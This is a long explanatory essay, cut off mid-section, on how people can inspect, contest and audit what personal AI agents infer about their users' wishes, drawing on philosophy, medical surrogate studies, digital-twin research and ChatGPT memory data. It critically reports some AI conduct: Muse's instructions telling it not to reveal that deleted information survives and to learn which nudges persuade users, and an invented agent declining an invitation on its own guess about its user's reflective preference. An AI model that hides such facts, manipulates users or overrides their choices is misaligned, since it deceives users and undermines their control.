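# Auditing and contesting a personal AI agent's model of what its principal would want

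## What a personal agent's model of its principal contains

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person over time, using that person's accounts, messages and history. That person is its principal, a term from the law of agency, and the company that builds or runs the agent is its vendor. To be useful without asking about everything, the agent needs a preference model, which is everything it holds about what the principal wants, such as which emails can wait and how much a hotel may cost. This information may be held in written text or in the neural network that runs the agent. Part of it concerns things the principal has never said. Whether anyone can check the model depends first on what it contains and where that information is held.

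In an invented example, Joan's agent reads her messages, keeps her calendar and has her permission to answer invitations. On Wednesday, a friend invites her to dinner the next evening. Joan has accepted nine of the last eleven such invitations, but the agent declines this one because it predicts that she would prefer an evening of rest if she stopped to think about the week she is having. She finds out on Thursday afternoon. Whether she is grateful or furious, she may want to know what the decision was based on.

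### Agents now in use

Agents that act unprompted on a model of their user reached the mass market in autumn 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched its version, called dots, on 29 September. *Introducing dots* presents them as always-on agents and as an extension of the user. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and works through the apps its user connects. According to OpenAI's help page *Getting started with your dot*, a dot starts with context from ChatGPT memory, the information about a user that ChatGPT keeps between conversations, and then learns how the user likes to work. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, adds that dots learn what matters to their users and find ways to help before anyone asks. A dot might notice that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and start a refund request once the user approves.

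The user chooses what a dot may do alone, reviews its work and can pause it. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists Custom Rules, through which users set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. In *OpenAI's Dots* (2026), a reviewer's account of the first few days, Voorhees found that a new dot has little access and asks for more as tasks require it. Most of these controls govern what the agent may do and have less bearing on what it may conclude. Joan's agent had permission to answer invitations, but that didn't make its view of her correct.

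Meta launched its own agent, Muse, on 8 September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an agent that proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas. Muse's internal instructions sit in files that users can open, which makes it unusually easy to study how it builds its picture of a user. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) drew on these files. It reports that every hour Muse updates written dossiers on the user and on people who come up in the chats, messages and emails it has read, including people who have never used Muse. The dossiers record how people met, what interests they share and what they have quarrelled about. Every night Muse analyses the day's conversations. It is designed to infer users' goals, including goals they "have not said out loud", and to work out which prompts they respond to. The instructions give the example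 of a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 PM. Meta did not dispute these findings, and replied that Muse remembers what matters most to people so that it can be a helpful assistant.

### What she said, what the agent inferred, what it predicts

Some of what Joan's agent relied on came from Joan. In March she told it that she was trying to sleep more. The agent may have misquoted her, left out that she meant one bad month, or kept the statement long after it stopped being true. But anyone who can find her original message could use it to settle most disputes about what she said.

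Other content consists of things the agent inferred about Joan that she did not say. Suppose she pushed back the next day's first meeting after three of her last five weeknight dinners, and the agent concluded that late dinners wear her out. The calendar shows that she moved the meetings but not why. Perhaps the friend lives an hour away, or Joan was glad to postpone those meetings. An inference like this can at least be tested. If it is right, the next late dinner should have the same effect. Joan also probably has an opinion about why she moved the meetings.

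*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that deliberately makes such inferences, and its design shows how much interpretation they involve. The bottom layer holds observations, which are factual descriptions of what a user did. A language model groups observations that recur or conflict, and for each group it writes an "insight", a claim about the user's motives with links to the supporting evidence. The procedure then runs again on the insights, so each higher layer draws only on the one below it. A single observation can feed several insights. For example, a user who juggles administrative tasks looks over-committed if the system groups that fact with her volunteering for extra lab service, but seems to be procrastinating productively if the system groups it with a lot of unfinished urgent work.

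Zhao and her co-authors collected 174 ratings of output from the system and an existing method, on a scale from −3 to 3. The system's insights scored 1.17 for depth, against −0.37 for the older method, and 1.30 for accuracy, against 1.72. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that the insights were deeper without sacrificing accuracy. The insights did score lower on accuracy, though, as one would expect if motives are harder to get right than habits.

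But the agent declined because of a claim about Joan's reflective preference, meaning what she would want after enough information and thought. This is also an inference, since she never said it, but the usual ways of checking an inference fail. No message records the preference, because Joan has not done the reflecting. Her past behaviour does not settle it either. Her nine acceptances out of eleven are evidence against the agent's claim if habit is a good guide to what she wants, but very weak evidence if the agent's whole point is that habit leads her astray. The refusal also ruled out the most natural test, which was to see whether she came home from the dinner glad or exhausted. If Joan says on Thursday that she is annoyed, a defender of the agent can reply that annoyance is not reflection either, and she will find this awkward to answer because it might be correct.

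There is a serious case for building agents that make such predictions anyway. An agent that only repeats or speeds up what people already do can work against them. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a student who has ChatGPT complete her homework although she wants to master the subject. People also struggle to describe their needs, so asking them more questions will not always help. The team tested an agent, Dawn, that observed the computer use of 12 people for at least four days each and then proposed actions on their behalf. Across 140 ratings of 35 tasks, actions guided by insights were significantly better at addressing underlying needs (t = 2.69, p = 0.01) and just as useful in the short run. The trial was small, and participants' ratings at the time may not match the later judgements that reflective preferences are meant to predict.

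### When there is no settled preference to report

Joan has so far had a preference for the agent to get right or wrong, but Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that people often have none. Drawing on older research on choice, they hold that people construct many of their preferences along the way, from what they encounter and learn. Most agents, and most tests of agents, instead assume an expert user who could say exactly what she wants if pressed.

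Their model of this process, CoPref, treats a choice as a set of features F, such as the price or fabric of a garment. At turn t of a conversation the person has formed preferences over only a subset, S_t ⊆ F; the expert user is the special case in which S_t = F throughout. What it takes to add a feature to the subset depends on the feature:

- A *search* feature, such as price, needs only a question.
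- An *experience* feature needs examples, because the person knows what she likes when she sees it.
- A *credence* feature needs an explanation. Few shoppers have a view on viscose versus lyocell until somebody tells them the difference.

To test the idea, the team asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater with an AI agent's help. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. None could state a preference on every feature at first, although 28% had claimed to be very familiar with sweaters. Participants gave a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. Any non-empty answer counted as a preference, so some may have had little substance. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for everyone, so an agent cannot work out in advance which questions a given person can answer.

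The same paper tests five language models on simulated shoppers built on CoPref. Each model talked with a shopper for up to five turns, then recommended five items, from which the shopper picked one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, led the shopper to the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the full preferences at the outset, and 27.6% of the time when it had to help the shopper form them. None of the five models passed 56% on clothes, films or books. The models could find suitable items but failed because they described them badly or taught the shopper too little to recognise the right one. Stronger models have since appeared and these scores will have dated, but the sweater result does not depend on those scores.

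If people lack settled views about sweaters, they may well lack them about how to spend their evenings. Joan may have no opinion on how many free nights she needs until something, possibly the refusal itself, makes her consider it. Her complaint on Thursday and her gratitude would then both be partly views she formed that afternoon. The two papers also suggest different conduct. An agent following Zhao acts on the need it has inferred, whereas one following Saracay would have told Joan that late dinners tend to be followed by postponed meetings and let her decide.

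The second course is safer for Joan, but an agent that helps a person form a view also influences that view. CoPref doesn't model this influence, because each simulated shopper has a fixed target item that determines the preference that emerges, whatever the agent does. Preferences in the model also never change once formed, a simplification Saracay and colleagues acknowledge.

### Where the content sits

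Joan could not find all of this in one place even if the vendor were willing to show her everything. The most accessible part is the text of memory entries, which are stored sentences about the user, such as "Joan is trying to sleep more", that the software gives to the model in later conversations. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) reported a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries, most of which the AI had initiated rather than the user. Komando's *How to see and delete what ChatGPT remembers about you* (2026) notes that ChatGPT's Memory Summary may not show everything the system remembers from past chats.

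The network itself also holds relevant content, in its activations and its weights. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular conversation. As it processes Joan's messages, it may come to represent her as exhausted and act accordingly without writing this down. Weights are the numbers fixed by training, and they are typically the same for every user of a product. They carry general assumptions, perhaps that tired people are better off at home. These assumptions probably matter most for reflective preferences, because there the agent has the least evidence about Joan in particular.

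The vendor also supplies instructions to the model along with the user's messages. In many products the principal never sees these instructions. Muse is a partial exception because its file browser shows them. A Meta executive has said that the company wants people to be able to look, but TIME points out that it is unclear how many users know they can. One line telling the agent to protect users' rest would be enough to determine how it handles Joan's evening, even if the line doesn't mention her. Information can also pass from users to the vendor. Muse's instructions direct agents to remove names and pass on lessons, such as when nudges are most persuasive. Meta says it uses these lessons to improve the product overall and does not share them directly between users' agents. A vendor could therefore keep something it learned from Joan where a search for her name would not find it.

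### Inspecting, correcting, contesting, auditing

When Joan opens the agent's files and reads that late dinners wear her out, she is inspecting the agent's model of her. Principals can inspect the memory entries that the vendor displays, but not the agent's activations. The vendor can inspect those, as can researchers who have a copy of the weights and tools for reading them. Joan cannot tell from the entry alone whether it caused the refusal, since the agent might have declined without it.

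She can correct the model by deleting or rewriting the sentence. Meta says that users can always tell Muse to "forget" specific things, but TIME found that the message in which the user shared the information may survive. Muse's instructions tell it not to point this out. The agent may also make a deleted inference again the next time it reads her calendar, if the evidence is still there. Only the vendor can correct its own instructions or the weights of a model it runs.

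Contesting an inference, or an action based on it, means disputing it in a way that obliges the agent or the vendor to respond. If Joan asks why the agent turned down her friend, the agent or the vendor has to give the grounds or withdraw the conclusion. This obligation has to come from a rule built into the agent, a commitment by the vendor, or the law. Editing a file or pressing a pause button doesn't create it. Her friend may also have reason to contest something if the agent keeps a page on him, but he has no account from which to do it.

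An audit is a systematic check of the preference model or its effects. Joan could do a small one by reviewing every memory entry once a month, or by listing every invitation the agent refused, but she would see only her own account. If the vendor changed one instruction and the agent began declining evenings out for thousands of tired people, each of them would find a single, fairly plausible refusal. Only the vendor, or an outsider able to run many accounts and compare them, could notice the pattern.

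## What would make a claim about someone's wishes right or wrong

An audit needs something to compare the preference model with, so Joan could read every memory entry her agent holds and still not know whether the agent was right about her. She can check claims about what she said against her old messages, but it is much less obvious what fact, if any, would make a claim about her reflective preference true.

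### Asking a better-informed Joan

Philosophers have long studied a closely related question, what is good for a person. The simplest answer is whatever she desires, but this fails when the desire rests on a mistake. A post on the forum LessWrong by crazy88 and a co-author gives the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass because she thinks it holds water, when it holds bleach. One repair is to ask what she would want if she knew all the facts. But a fully informed person would not want to look up the times of a film, because she would already know them, even though looking them up may be what her ordinary self should do.

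In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton avoided this difficulty by making the informed self an adviser. For a person A, the adviser is A+, who is A with full knowledge of his own psychology, history and circumstances, unlimited imagination and no faults in reasoning about means to ends. The test is what A+ "would want his non-idealized self A to want" in A's actual situation, as quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007). Joan+ would know how the dinner would go, how Joan would sleep afterwards and how her friend would take a refusal. The agent was right if Joan+ would want Joan to stay at home.

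This gives the agent's claim a definite meaning. However, nobody can question Joan+, and some philosophers doubt that there is a single Joan+. crazy88 and the co-author summarise four objections that David Sobel published in 1994. One is that a person's outlook changes with age, so Joan at 30 and Joan at 50 would have different ideal advisers, who may disagree. Picking one adviser looks arbitrary, and combining their views requires some way to weigh them against each other.

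Sobel also argued that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one may leave her unable to judge another fairly. It might not help to have the adviser live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. With all those memories, the adviser may see each life very differently from the person who lived it, and the process might drive her mad. She might also find Joan's ordinary life so limited by comparison that she thought Joan would be better off dead.

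Connie Rosati added two arguments in 1995. The first was that a person's good must connect with something she cares about, and an adviser who knows everything may have lost that connection. For example, Joan's adviser needs empathy to grasp how much it hurts Joan's friends to hear their faults listed, but if Joan has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may not matter to her. Second, Rosati doubted that one person could fully appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. She thought that anyone changeable enough to do so would have no personality left on which to base a preference for either. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, replied that her arguments show that an ideal adviser is puzzling but not that one is impossible. He added that they apply only to theories that require knowing everything, and not to a theory about what a person would want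 if she knew as much as she is capable of knowing.

In Joan's case the objections matter little for one dinner. She doesn't need to live several lives to understand that the restaurant is an hour away and her first meeting is at eight. But an agent that declines dinners for years helps determine whether she becomes sociable or solitary, and two well-informed versions of Joan could disagree about that without either being mistaken. The LessWrong post proposes simulating many versions of a person, developed along different paths, and letting them vote and trade like a parliament. The post argues that this avoids all of Sobel's objections except the one about contempt for ordinary life. It acknowledges that somebody would have to choose the members, and an auditor would want to know who chose them.

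### The same behaviour from opposite wishes

Since Joan+ is out of reach, an agent may try to infer Joan's wishes from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone is not enough. They divide any explanation of a person into a reward function R and a planner p. R scores each action in each situation by how much she wants it. p turns those scores into behaviour, and contains all her rationality and biases. Her policy π lists what she does in every situation, and an explanation fits if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching her for longer would not help.

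Suppose Joan always accepts dinner with her friend and always declines drinks with colleagues. Let R be 1 for accepting the dinner or declining the drinks, and 0 for the other two actions. At least three explanations fit this behavior.

| Joan | Reward | Planner | Dinner | Drinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | R | Picks the action with the highest score | Accepts | Declines |
| Anti-rational | −R | Picks the action with the lowest score | Accepts | Declines |
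| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Follows a fixed habit, whatever the scores | Accepts | Declines |

The anti-rational Joan scores accepting the dinner at −1 and declining it at 0, and she picks the option with the lower score, so she goes. She behaves exactly as the rational Joan does in every situation, but to help her, an agent would have to decline the dinner and send her to the drinks. Nothing the agent did would matter to the indifferent Joan.

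Any reward function fits Joan's behaviour when paired with a planner that outputs π whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem about regret, the value lost by not following the best policy for the true reward. Whatever an agent does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible, and Joan's behaviour cannot rule that function out.

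When too many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Any explanation that fits already contains π, because applying p to R produces it, so no explanation can be much shorter than π itself. The three degenerate explanations come very close to this minimum. For example, "she does π whatever she wants" and "she wants to do whatever π says" each add about a line to π. A sensible account of Joan has to include much more, such as how far politeness and tiredness each affect her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, the bias by which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay. A full account would have to state how strong it is for chocolate and for wine. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore favours the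 degenerate ones over the sensible one. It also gives almost no reason to prefer a sensible account to its opposite, since putting a minus sign in front of both p and R adds almost nothing to the program.

These results hold for any programming language in which a few basic operations are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible accounts are longer, and they argue for this but do not prove it.

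People nevertheless judge one another's mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these do not come from observation. Nobody seriously believes that Joan is anti-rational, but it takes an assumption of this kind to rule that out. The dispute that matters in practice is between more plausible readings. Her nine acceptances out of eleven could mean that she loves these dinners or that she finds it hard to say no. Similarly, two users whose visible answers are identical may want different things. An agent that settles on one reading has used an assumption that somebody supplied, perhaps through training or the vendor's instructions, and an auditor can at least ask to see that assumption in writing.

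Joan can also tell the agent which reading is right. That helps a great deal if we assume that people report their wishes more or less correctly. The assumption is mild but not entirely safe, since Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

### Is there a rational person inside?

The agent's claim about Joan divides her into a part that wants rest and a part that keeps saying yes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who treat people this way. When a person's choices are inconsistent, these economists label some of them as errors and reconstruct the preferences she would have acted on had she reasoned correctly. Infante and his co-authors argue that this assumes a rational agent with consistent preferences trapped inside a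 faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no good reason to believe such an agent exists. Suppose a diner takes cake when it is at the front of the cafeteria counter and fruit when the fruit is there. Even if he had perfect attention, knowledge and self-control, his appetite might still depend on what he sees first. He has made no error of reasoning, so correcting his reasoning would not uncover a true preference between cake and fruit.

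Agents built on language models may be especially prone to this. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people with language models instructed to answer as those people would. The models were "hyper-rational". They tended to show perfect knowledge where people had gaps, and they did not reproduce two well-known ways in which adding an option to a menu shifts human choices. If an agent's model of Joan is more rational and better informed than she is, it could easily be mistaken for a model of what she would want on reflection.

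In the trial of the agent Dawn, the system detected that one participant spent time on both his research and cooking with friends, and presented this as a harmful tension. He told Zhao and colleagues that the claim made him wonder whether his life was in disarray because he cooked too much. He agreed that the two activities competed for his time, but not that this was bad.

The best reply to Infante and his co-authors comes from an earlier debate. David Enoch had argued that anyone who thinks a person's desires determine what is good for her has no reason to prefer improved desires to actual ones. It makes sense to put a new battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answered that added information is meant to give the person an accurate idea of what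 an option would be like. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it and still love it when she tries it. In a careful test of which ice cream she likes best, she rinses her mouth between flavours so that she reacts to the ice cream and not to her toothpaste. The test doesn't require anyone to know the right answer beforehand, or assume that she has an inner self who already knew it.

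This reply justifies less than Joan's agent assumed. If Joan had forgotten an early flight, the agent could say that she would decline once reminded, and it could check by reminding her. Sobel's argument supports such corrections, but it does not justify disregarding her habits, moods and loyalties and treating what is left as her real wishes.

### Four tests an auditor can run

The easiest test is to show Joan the claim and ask whether she agrees with it now. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy this way with nine people. Inferred motives scored lower, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.08). One participant in the later trial thought a therapist would have needed several meetings to learn what the system had inferred about her. Another, whom the system had observed only during spring break, found that it described who she was at that moment. But people accept wrong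 descriptions of themselves too. Joan's agreement today would also be an immediate reaction, like her annoyance on Thursday, rather than a view she reached by reflecting.

One test is whether Joan later agrees with the claim. The auditor records it and asks her after she has lived with the decision or thought it over. But she may have changed in the meantime. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that most patients' wishes about end-of-life care are stable, but that about 30% of patients change theirs unpredictably. If Joan disagrees after six months, the agent may have been wrong, or it may have been right at the time and she has changed since. Her agreement would be ambiguous too, because six months of quiet evenings arranged by the agent may have given her a taste for them.

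An auditor who distrusts what people say about themselves can test the agent on held-out choices instead. He hides some of Joan's past decisions, has the agent predict them from the rest, and counts the correct predictions. Joan's vanity cannot affect the score, but the test rewards the agent for predicting her mistakes too. If she accepts dinners out of guilt, a model that predicts every acceptance gets a perfect score, while a model of what Joan+ would advise scores lower.

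The remaining test is whether the answer stays the same when the auditor rewords the question, changes the order of the options or adds an irrelevant detail. Joan's own answers may change, which would suggest that she has no settled preference for the agent to report. The agent's answers may change too. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, accept their critics' point that a language model's predictions can depend on how politely somebody phrases the request. The auditor learns less from a pass than from a failure, because an agent instructed to protect every user's rest would give the same answer about Joan however anyone asked.

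The nearest practical substitute for Joan+ probably combines several of these. Joan would get the facts she lacked, have a few days to consider them, and then be asked in two different ways. This is close to the limited-information theory that Rosati's arguments don't rule out, but it takes too long for small decisions such as most dinner invitations.

### Relatives and patient preference predictors

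Of the four tests, held-out choices have produced the most figures, many of them from medicine. When a patient can no longer decide, most US states direct doctors to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who is supposed to choose as the patient would have chosen. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report the results of their 2006 review of 16 studies. Researchers had asked patients what they would want in hypothetical scenarios and asked their surrogates to guess the answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, which gave 19,526 paired answers, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had picked did no better than next of kin.

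In those studies, discussing the person's wishes beforehand did not improve surrogates' guesses either. *I Wish I Knew* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about couples, and adds that such talks mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. Research on dementia is less discouraging. The studies in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* have a median agreement of 71% (range 33% to 100%), and in at least one of them, prior discussion was associated with markedly better guesses.

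Whether 68% is good depends on how accurately someone could predict a patient's wishes without knowing the patient. Shalowitz and colleagues used opinion surveys to build a rule, which predicts that everyone wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and that nobody wants it otherwise. In the scenarios where the rule and the surrogates could be compared, which were mostly easier ones, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%.

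*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of 200 patient-surrogate pairs using stroke scenarios, shows that a high score can be misleading. Surrogates predicted with 96% accuracy whether patients would accept a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so guessing yes every time would have scored 97.5%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.18 in this scenario and about zero in another.

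Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed replacing or assisting the surrogate with a patient preference predictor, which would use surveys of people similar to the patient. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction from group statistics does not respect the patient as an individual. Earp and colleagues responded by proposing a personalised version, a language model trained on the patient's own writings and records, but they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested a different method first, using survey data on 1,811 people in Switzerland. Its models predicted whether a person would want resuscitation with up to 70.6% accuracy and did better than the participants' partners. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a page from the Singapore group behind the personalised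 version, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. Interpreting either number requires knowing how often guessing the most common answer every time would have been right.

Language models do not always learn much from a person's own examples. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on choices between treatments. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then stopped improving. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models given 20 of a person's decisions about who should receive a kidney predicted the rest little or no better than without them. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 82%, so the examples did contain the person's preferences, but the language models failed to extract them.

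*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* gives a reason to expect such failures. Imitating someone's writing is a different task from predicting her medical choices, though the two coincide when her writings bear directly on the decision. Earp and colleagues reply that only experiments will show how good the predictors can get. They concede that nobody can finally confirm a prediction about an incapacitated patient, since even one who recovers may not give the answer she would have given before. Joan's case is easier because someone can at least remind her of things and ask her again.

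### Digital twins

A digital twin, in this research, is a language model that receives a record of a real person and answers new questions as that person would. In the best-known study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins of about 1,000 Americans from two-hour interviews in 2024. They scored each twin relative to how consistently the person answered the same survey two weeks later, so 1.0 means the twin matches the person's answers as well as she matches them herself. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the twins scored 0.83 on a general social survey, or 0.86 with survey answers added to the interview, and 0.66 on economic games. A model given only demographic facts such as age and sex scored 0.74 on the social survey.

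Another set of twins, Twin-2K-500, draws on about 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) puts its accuracy at 71.7%, which is 87.7% of people's own consistency. Peng and colleagues then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on participants from this pool and their twins. They measured accuracy as one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. They also measured correlation across people, which shows whether people who give higher answers have twins that do too.

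| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The person's full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Fourteen demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Using the full record improved the correlation but was barely more accurate than using demographics alone. On average, the twins' answers were closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. Accuracy tended to be higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

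Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a digital twin can score well while capturing little about the individual. They split each answer into the average person's answer and the individual's deviation from it. For most questions the deviations are modest, so a model that always gives the average answer looks accurate. In all four datasets they examined, predicting the average beat the twins by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. On Twin-2K-500, the average answer reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, and the twin reached 89.0%. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, also warns that low average error is not evidence of individualised behaviour. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception in that study, but only for some traits.

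Twin-2K-500 asked people some questions twice, about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues used the repeats to check how much of the deviations was unpredictable noise, and found that 61.2% of their variance was stable. A general tendency to answer high or low accounted for only 6.4 percentage points of this. The other 54.8 were specific to the person and question, as when somebody likes jazz more than most people do and coriander less. The twins recovered about a tenth of that part, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

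The twins' predictions do contain some information about individuals. They explained a small share of individual variation, 4.4%, which fell to almost nothing when Ahn and colleagues scored them against the wrong people. An auditor could run the same swap on a personal agent to see whether its claims about Joan fit other users equally well. Richer records helped only modestly, and fine-tuning on human answers made the results worse. Newer models have since overtaken those that Peng's group and Ahn's used, but the most recent they tried, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were no better at telling people apart than the older GPT-4.1.

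A personal agent has material that the twins lacked. Joan's replies to eleven dinner invitations come close to repeated answers to one question, which is the kind of evidence that predicted people best. Her agent could probably predict her twelfth reply rather well. But she has never said what she would want after thinking about her week, and the agent may have little evidence about that beyond what people like her usually want.

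## Written profiles and memories that the principal can read and edit

Joan could at least find out what her agent has concluded about her. This is easiest if the conclusions are written in plain sentences that she can read and edit. Many products now work partly this way, though editing the sentences gives her less control than she might expect.

### From student models to plain sentences

From the 1990s onwards, the computer scientist Judy Kay argued that user models should be *scrutable*, meaning that people should be able to inspect what a system holds about them, see the evidence for it and correct it. Much of her work concerned teaching software, which estimates what each student knows. A student who thought the estimate unfair could check the evidence for it.

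This became harder when recommender systems, the software that picks news or films for people, began to represent each user as a long list of numbers learned from clicks, which nobody can usefully correct by hand. Language models made a readable alternative practical. *Co-Authoring the Self* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites the argument by Filip Radlinski and colleagues (2022) for profiles in ordinary language, which users can review and revise and which can keep up with sharp changes in taste.

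Editing such a profile changes little unless the system works from the same sentences that the person reads. Li, Van den Burg and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling User Agency in Scalable Content Recommendations with Large Language Models*, built a recommender with this property. For each item in a user's history, a language model lists interests that might have drawn her to it. The software groups similar interests, and the model writes one phrase for each group, such as "Sports Comebacks and Underdog Stories". Another model turns the phrases and the available articles into vectors, so that the software can measure how similar they are. The score of an article c is then

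score(c) = w₁ · sim(d₁, c) + w₂ · sim(d₂, c) + … + wₘ · sim(dₘ, c)

where d₁ to dₘ are the phrases, sim is the similarity between a phrase and the article, and each weight w sets how much its phrase counts. The software fits the weights to what the user clicked on and what she ignored. Over several rounds, the language model also rewrites the phrases after seeing which articles they ranked wrongly.

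Readability did not reduce accuracy here. On news, the system ranked an article the user had clicked above one they had not clicked 76.9% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the best competing system.

Li and colleagues then edited 100 users' profiles themselves. When they added an interest in a topic such as politics or music, 88% of users received articles about it. When they removed a topic, 15% still received articles about it, probably because other phrases in the profile overlapped with it. Users also cannot express a dislike in the profile. In a system like this, Joan could delete a phrase about late dinners but could not write that she never wants them. If she saw only the phrases and not their weights, she could approve every line and still misjudge the profile's effect.

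### From a remark to an answer

In a typical product, when Joan mentions in March that she is trying to sleep more, a language model turns the remark into a memory entry. When she asks something months later, the software retrieves some of the stored entries, and the model may or may not use them in its answer. Joan can see and change different things at each step.

The principal has the most control over the source material, because she decides what to type and which accounts to connect. But that material includes much more than what she tells the agent. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the sources can include past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, also uses a person's age and gender, and interests that Meta derives from her activity across its products, including the ads she views.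 Meta (2026) advertises that Muse can act on details a person mentioned only once.

Users seldom take part in memory extraction. One exception is a small vendor, Odin AI. In its *Memory Settings*, new entries wait in a "Pending" tab until somebody approves or rejects them. The tab shows the message that triggered each entry and a confidence score. This is close to what Kay had in mind, but the same panel can list all users' memories, so the person approving an entry may not be the person it describes.

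Most products let users read and delete at least some stored entries. OpenAI has complicated this by adding a system that synthesises memory, which *Dreaming* says was built to deal with memories that were stale or wrong. If it works, Joan's remark from March should fade once it stops being true. However, a synthesis is a step further from her own words. Caswell points out in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* that users can quickly spot and delete a wrong fact they stated, while a wrong assumption the system made is the hardest error to see. Some assistants have no written entry for the user to read. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that adapts to its user by activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its internal activations.

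ChatGPT shows users some of what it retrieved, but only after it has replied. According to the website longform.social, a user can tap an icon below a reply to see which chats, files, instructions and memories shaped it, and can then ask why a memory applied or correct it. She can also choose "Don't mention this again", but this only makes unwanted references less frequent. To remove the information, she has to delete it from every place that holds it, including archived chats and connected apps. The icon appears under chat replies, but Joan's complaint is about a message that her agent sent to somebody else, so she would need the same list attached to the agent's actions.

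### What ChatGPT wrote down

The best evidence on what ChatGPT memory entries contain is *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the study of 2,050 entries that Tech Times UK reported. It used the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, mostly in the United States and Europe, who had requested their data from OpenAI and donated it for research. Sixty-five of them had memory entries.

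Dash and colleagues searched the message that triggered each entry for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that", to find out whether the user or ChatGPT had started it. Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained such a request, so ChatGPT created 96% of entries without a detected one. The search probably missed requests in unusual wording, and it may also have missed some in other languages, since 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in a language other than English. But the gap is too wide for missed requests to change the result much. OpenAI's policy also allows ChatGPT to save anything that could be useful later without being asked.

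According to the same policy, OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to store sensitive information unless users ask. But when the team used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to label the entries, it found specially protected data in 7% of them, most often about health. Of the participants, 54% had at least one such entry. These figures are approximate, because GPT-4o and the human annotators agreed only 74% of the time on what counted as personal data.

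Its labels were more reliable for psychological content, where agreement averaged 93%. By this measure, 52% of the entries describe the user's mental states. Of these, 73% concern desires, which include preferences, hopes and goals, while 16% concern intentions, 14% emotions and 11% beliefs. One entry can fall into several categories. An example is "User wants to focus on improving self-regulation." So a large part of what ChatGPT stores is already a preference model, though few of these people had asked for one.

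People who don't want to supply such material can make their questions less personal. Dash and colleagues trained models to do this rewording, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on 36 questions, nearly all the reworded versions revealed less about the user, and about nine in ten still got an equally useful answer. Rewording helps someone who wants information, but it does less for Joan, who needs her agent to know a good deal about her and objects only to one conclusion it drew.

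### Grounded in the record, but not necessarily endorsed

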